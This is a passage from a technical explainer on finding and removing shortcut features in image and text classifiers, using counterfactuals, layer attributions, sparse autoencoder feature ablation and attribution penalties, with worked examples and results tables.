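Even a realistic edit can be too narrow to reveal a shortcut. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, many image regions besides the metal token indicated the hospital, so a developer could correctly find that removing the token has little effect and still overlook the model's reliance on the hospital.

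### What generated counterfactuals add

Editing by hand works for a tag but not for features like the shape of an eyebrow, which nobody can cut out. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers $z$ and reconstructs it with a decoder $D$. They change $z$ in the direction that lowers the score of the classifier $f_b$ under test:

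$$z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda \, \frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z}.$$

They increase $\lambda$ until the score has dropped by 0.6 or starts to rise again. Because the decoder can draw only images like those it was trained on, $D(z_\lambda)$ usually remains a plausible face. Changing the pixels directly could instead lower the score by adding invisible noise.

The developer doesn't have to choose the feature, since the classifier's gradient determines what changes. To identify it, Cohen and colleagues run the original and altered reconstructions through a second classifier $f_1$, which detects some other attribute. They then divide the change in its score by the change in the score of the classifier under test. With $\Delta$ for the score after the alteration minus the score before it, this is

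$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\Delta f_1}{\Delta f_b}.$$

If a smile score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and an eyebrow score falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the relative change is 0.6/0.6 = 1. If the eyebrow score falls only to 0.74, the relative change is 0.06/0.6 = 0.1.

To check the method, they built a biased smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the score of a classifier for arched eyebrows. On one example image, the relative change for eyebrows was 0.01 with the original classifier and 0.97 with the biased one. The first number serves as a control, showing that the autoencoder didn't always alter the eyebrows when it removed a smile. Since the eyebrow score had a weight of 0.3, it accounts for about 0.3 × 0.97, or 29%, of the fall in the biased classifier's output. The 0.97 therefore doesn't mean that this classifier relied almost entirely on eyebrows.

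Cohen and colleagues also applied the method to existing classifiers for facial attributes, with 400 images per class. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in both the labels and the predictions, but the relative change was low, which suggests that the classifier didn't use the correlation. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated but had a high relative change. The correlation between predictions on ordinary test images is therefore poor evidence for or against reliance.

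The method needs a classifier for each suspected attribute, so a hospital would need one that detects the tag. The autoencoder must also be able to reproduce the feature. If it blurs small letters, the reconstruction will lack the tag even before the test begins.

Subtracting the counterfactual from the original image gives another map, but it shows every change, including those that didn't affect the score. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) makes this objection and adds that the difference map quickly gets worse when the counterfactual is imperfect. The paper instead uses the counterfactual as the baseline for integrated gradients, which divides the change in score among the pixels that differ. If features are redundant, the credit a feature gets along that path can still differ from the model's reliance on it, so the developer would have to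 confirm the result by changing one feature at a time.

### Accuracy where the correlation is broken

Interventions test whether the score changes, while accuracy within each group shows whether the reliance causes mistakes. In an ordinary test set, the informative groups may be tiny. Only ten of the 200 radiographs counted earlier broke the correlation. If a network gets seven of those ten right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such images runs from about 35% to 93%. For some of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues instead selected test images so that each combination of label and sensitive attribute made up a quarter of the set.

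The two kinds of test can disagree. If accuracy falls sharply on untagged sick patients but removing the tag has no effect, the network may rely on some other trace of the hospital. The disease may also be harder to see in the untagged patients, so the fall in accuracy alone doesn't prove that there is a shortcut.

If the edit changes the score but accuracy does not fall, the effect may be too weak to change many decisions, or the feature may be a *suppressor*, which has no association with the label but helps the model correct another feature. Suppose a reading $a$ is the cloudiness of the lungs plus the exposure of the scan, and $b$ is the exposure alone, which is unrelated to the disease. The model $a - b$ recovers the cloudiness exactly. For $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives 0.9 to $a$ and −0.3 to $b$, and changing $b$ alone changes the score.

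*Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises integrated gradients, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations for giving importance to such variables. The criticism is justified if the aim is to find what is associated with the disease. The attribution to $b$ and the result of the intervention both describe the model correctly. But a developer who mistook $b$ for a shortcut and removed it would leave the model with the uncorrected reading $a$ and make its predictions worse.

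## Can the reliance be located inside the network and removed?

A developer who confirms that her model relies on a hospital tag can crop the tag out of every scan. She can't remove gender from a biography this way, because pronouns, first names and many other words carry information about it. Image style is just as hard to remove. An attribution map of single words or pixels splits the credit for such a feature into many small pieces.

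Suppose a classifier recognises nurses by one word for a medical duty, $n$, and by ten words that are more common in biographies of women:

$$F = 0.3\,n + 0.07\,(w_1 + \cdots + w_{10}).$$

When all eleven words are present, the score is 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives 0.3 to the duty word and 0.07 to each of the ten gendered words, so the duty word ranks first even though the gendered words together account for 70% of the score. But if the network combines the ten gendered words in a single hidden unit before computing the score, attributing the score to hidden units gives that unit 0.7.

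### Integrated gradients for a hidden layer

As the input moves along the straight line from the baseline, the activations of a hidden layer move too, usually along a curve. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, extend integrated gradients to the layer by integrating along this curve. If $h_j(\alpha)$ is the activation of unit $j$ when the input is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, the unit's attribution is

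$$\text{IG}_{h_j} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j} \, \frac{dh_j}{d\alpha} \, d\alpha.$$

This is the formula for a path method, applied to activations instead of pixels. By completeness, the attributions of all units in the layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the same total as for the pixels. The proof is the same, with $h$ in place of $x$, but it requires that the input affect the output only through the layer. The attributions in each such layer add up to the same total, so adding attributions from two layers would double-count.

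Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, arrived at the same quantity from the pixels. Their *conductance* measures how much of pixel $i$'s attribution flows through a hidden unit $y$:

$$\text{Cond}_i^y(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y} \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

Summing over all pixels gives the unit's total conductance. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that this total equals integrated gradients for the hidden layer. This result reduces the computation needed, because software no longer has to sum over pixels. At each step along the path, it instead multiplies the gradient for the unit by the change in the unit's activation since the previous step.

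Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image network with 5,484 filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern in different places). For each of 100 photographs, they switched off the filters with the highest conductance until the predicted class changed, which took 3.7 filters on average. Some filters, including one that responded to glare and one that responded to red areas, mattered for several unrelated classes. A developer might well want to investigate the glare filter.

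However, a unit's conductance, like a pixel's attribution, can differ from how much the network relies on it. Shrikumar and colleagues switched off a tenth of the units in a layer of a digit classifier and compared the change in output with the sum of those units' attributions. In the first convolutional layer, the mean error was 457.9 for integrated gradients and 457.3 for the plain gradient times the change in activation. Integrating along the path therefore didn't help predict the effect of removing only some of the units.

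### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Finding an important unit helps little if nobody can tell what it represents, and single units often respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called SAE features, from a large learned dictionary. These directions are usually easier to interpret than single units.

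Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE features to remove a shortcut from a profession classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained the classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's error would change if each SAE feature were set to zero, and keep the features with the largest effects.
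2. Inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data.

Measuring every effect in step 1 directly would take one run of the model per feature, and each dictionary has 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. Marks and colleagues therefore approximate the effects with integrated gradients. For a feature with activation $a$, the estimate is

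$$-a \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\frac{k}{N} a},$$

where $m$ is the classifier's error on the example and $N = 10$. (The published formula omits the division by $N$.) The path here is a straight line in the activation itself. If one feature shrinks to zero alone, completeness makes the exact integral equal to the effect of deleting that feature. But the method saves time by treating features that don't depend on one another in parallel, and if they all shrink together, redundant features share the credit again. The plain gradient was accurate enough in most of the model, but it underestimated effects in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients did much better.

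Step 1 left 67 features. To interpret a feature, the researchers read the passages of text that activated it most, and looked at which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant, such as features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

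| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 SAE features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 single neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Predictions would agree with gender 50% of the time if they were unrelated to it. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of profession and gender.

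This is strong evidence that the removal worked, because the balanced test measures the classifier's behaviour. The result of the further training is especially impressive, because the classifier did not go back to relying on gender even though it was trained on the same biased data. The comparison with single neurons also favoured the neurons, since the researchers used balanced labels to choose them.

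Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the shortcut in advance. The experiment doesn't fully test this claim, because the people who judged the features had designed it and knew the shortcut was gender. Someone who didn't know might have kept some of the 55 features. The SAEs also didn't capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and inspecting the features wouldn't reveal a shortcut in that remainder.

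### How repeatable is the removal?

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark. Instead of asking a person, it trains a simple classifier to predict the spurious attribute and removes the SAE features that contribute most to it. The score, as given in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}},$$

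where each $A$ is an accuracy on balanced data. Marks and colleagues' result without further training would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. *Aligned Training* (2026) applied the benchmark to a larger Pythia model and to Gemma 2 2B, and reports that its own way of training SAEs consistently beat the standard way on Pythia. The automatic version needs labels for the spurious attribute, though, so it can't find a shortcut that nobody has named.

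*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) also starts from a known cue. It finds SAE features that are more active, on average, in images with the cue than in images without it, and sets them to zero. This difference in activity shows that the network represents the cue, but the classifier might not use it, so the paper tries many cut-offs and chooses among them by accuracy on validation images.

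The choice of SAE also matters, because retraining one from a different random seed yields different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched the features of two SAEs trained on the same layer of an image network, then removed each feature and its match separately. The two removals had nearly the same effect on the network's output for only 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. A developer who removes a "gender feature" should therefore test that removal, even if someone else has reported success removing a similar feature.

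### Attention heads and neurons

Some shortcuts are concentrated enough to be removed without an SAE. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews. In about 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted one of two actors' names, one found only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. They ran the model on test reviews with the planted name and with a neutral name, and copied activations from one run into the other, one component at a time. The shortcut depended mainly on a few attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) in the last layers.

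Before the repair, inserting the name of the actor associated with the wrong label lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points on average. Switching off the heads reduced this drop to 6 points and barely changed accuracy on the original reviews. The name associated with negative reviews now lowered accuracy on positive reviews by less than 1 point, but the name associated with positive reviews still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 11. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can compensate for those that have been switched off.

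Eshuijs and colleagues tested how well attributions to words could distinguish planted names from neutral ones. Integrated gradients did worse than both LIME and their own method, which traces the label information in the influential heads back to the words it came from.

Image networks can be harder to repair. Le and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to detect skin cancer on photographs in which colour patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. They looked for neurons whose Grad-CAM heatmaps fell mostly on the patch, and cut those neurons' connections to the output. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose only from 37% to 40%. Many other neurons responded to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others. In another experiment, they more thoroughly removed the parts of the network that encoded the patch, and accuracy on malignant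 lesions *without* a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, apparently because those parts had also helped to recognise cancer.

### Turning down regions of an image

OSCAR, described earlier, scores image regions by how much they contribute to a shortcut. Achara and colleagues use these scores to weaken the shortcut without retraining the network. They subtract a second set of scores, which measures each region's contribution to the real task, so a positive result means that the region contributes more to the shortcut than to the task. They then multiply the positive regions of the network's last feature maps by one factor and the negative regions by another, just before the network averages those maps over the image. They chose the two factors on three quarters of the balanced test images and evaluated the result on the remaining quarter, repeating this with each quarter held out in turn.

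As a control, they repeated the procedure with the scores moved to the wrong places. The accuracies for the worst group were:

| Network and task | Unchanged | With OSCAR's scores | With displaced scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, hair colour | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Inception-v3, hair colour | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, fluid around the lungs | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Inception-v3, fluid around the lungs | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

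The first row shows a large gain, and the control shows that the location of the scores matters. The second is less certain, because results with displaced scores varied by about 11 points between displacements. On chest radiographs, the method achieved little or nothing. Achara and colleagues suggest this is because the fluid isn't always in the same place. The signs of a patient's sex are also spread over much of the image, whereas in a photograph of a face, the hair is mostly separate from the features that reveal gender.

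A better score for the worst group doesn't prove that the network now ignores the shortcut. Extreme multipliers can reverse a region's contribution, so that signs of one gender count as evidence for the opposite hair colour. This can offset the old shortcut on average while predictions still depend on gender.

### Penalising attributions during training

The alternative is to discourage the shortcut while the network learns. If developers can mark the pixels that shouldn't matter, they can add a penalty to the usual error $\ell$:

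$$L = \sum_{x} \Big( \ell(x) + \lambda \sum_i M_i(x) \, A_i(x)^2 \Big).$$

Here $A_i$ is the attribution to pixel $i$, $M_i$ is 1 for unwanted pixels and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a rule based on the tag has an average error of 0.10 and gives the tag an attribution of 0.7, while a rule based on the lungs has an error of 0.25. Without the penalty, training favours the tag rule. With $\lambda = 1$, and treating the tag as a single feature, the tag rule's total loss is $0.10 + 0.7^2 = 0.59$, which is higher than the lung rule's 0.25, so training favours the lung rule.

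Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced a penalty of this kind in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), using the plain gradient at the input as the attribution. Erion and colleagues later used expected gradients instead and generalised the idea to *attribution priors*, in which the penalty can be any function of the attributions that expresses what developers expect of them.

Chen and colleagues also used integrated gradients in the penalty, but to keep attributions stable when someone alters an image slightly. In one published example, they altered a photograph of a flower to disrupt its attribution map. The ordinary network's prediction remained correct, but only 0.1% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. With two versions of the penalty, 58.8% and 60.1% stayed. The example shows that training can change attributions a great deal, but not that a penalty removes a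 shortcut, because the experiment had no spurious feature.

### When the attribution vanishes and the reliance stays

Training with a penalty on attributions to the tag may lower those attributions without making the network ignore the tag. This can easily happen when the penalty is on the plain gradient. Suppose the score depends only on the tag's brightness $s$, and is 0 up to $s = 0.4$, rises to 1 at $s = 0.6$, and stays at 1 above that. If every training scan has either no tag ($s = 0$) or a bright one ($s = 1$), the gradient and the penalty are zero on all of them, even though the tag determines every prediction.

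Integrated gradients would catch this model, since completeness gives the tag the whole rise of 1. But a model that also uses the lungs can escape. Take $F = \min(c, 2s)$, with $c$ for clouded lungs and a black baseline:

| Scan | Score | $\text{IG}_c$ | $\text{IG}_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs, no tag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear lungs, tag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clouded lungs, no tag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clouded lungs, tag | 1 | 1 | 0 |

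The tag's attribution is zero on every scan, so the penalty is also zero. The score still depends on the tag, as in the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$. If every sick patient in the training data has a tag, this model also fits the data perfectly, so minimizing the error and the penalty does not favor the model $F = c$ over it.

Using the same scan with the tag edited out as the baseline closes this gap. Only the tag then differs between the two images, so by completeness its total attribution equals the change in score. But developers can penalise that change directly, without computing attributions. If they do penalise attributions, they should square them pixel by pixel, as in the formula above. Chen and colleagues point out that a penalty on the *sum* of attributions can stay small when large positive and negative ones cancel.

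How often trained networks escape in this way is unclear. The toy models only prove that it is possible, and Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't address the question. There is better evidence that measures of this kind can separate from behaviour in the opposite direction. Le and colleagues gave each neuron in the skin cancer network a score for how much of its heatmap fell on the colour patch, and repaired the network in two ways:

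| Network | Worst-group accuracy | Average neuron score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 0.40 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 71% | 0.39 |
| Connections pruned throughout the network | 73% | 0.18 |

The two repairs helped the worst group about equally, but only pruning changed the score. Retraining the last layer changed only how the network combined the neurons, not the neurons themselves. The score therefore didn't measure how much the network's mistakes still depended on the patch.

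A penalty also covers only the pixels that someone has marked, so a pneumonia network penalised for using the metal token could switch to another feature that identifies the hospital. Once developers have trained a network to produce a clean attribution map, a clean map is no longer independent evidence that the shortcut is gone. They still have to change the tags and check whether the predictions change.
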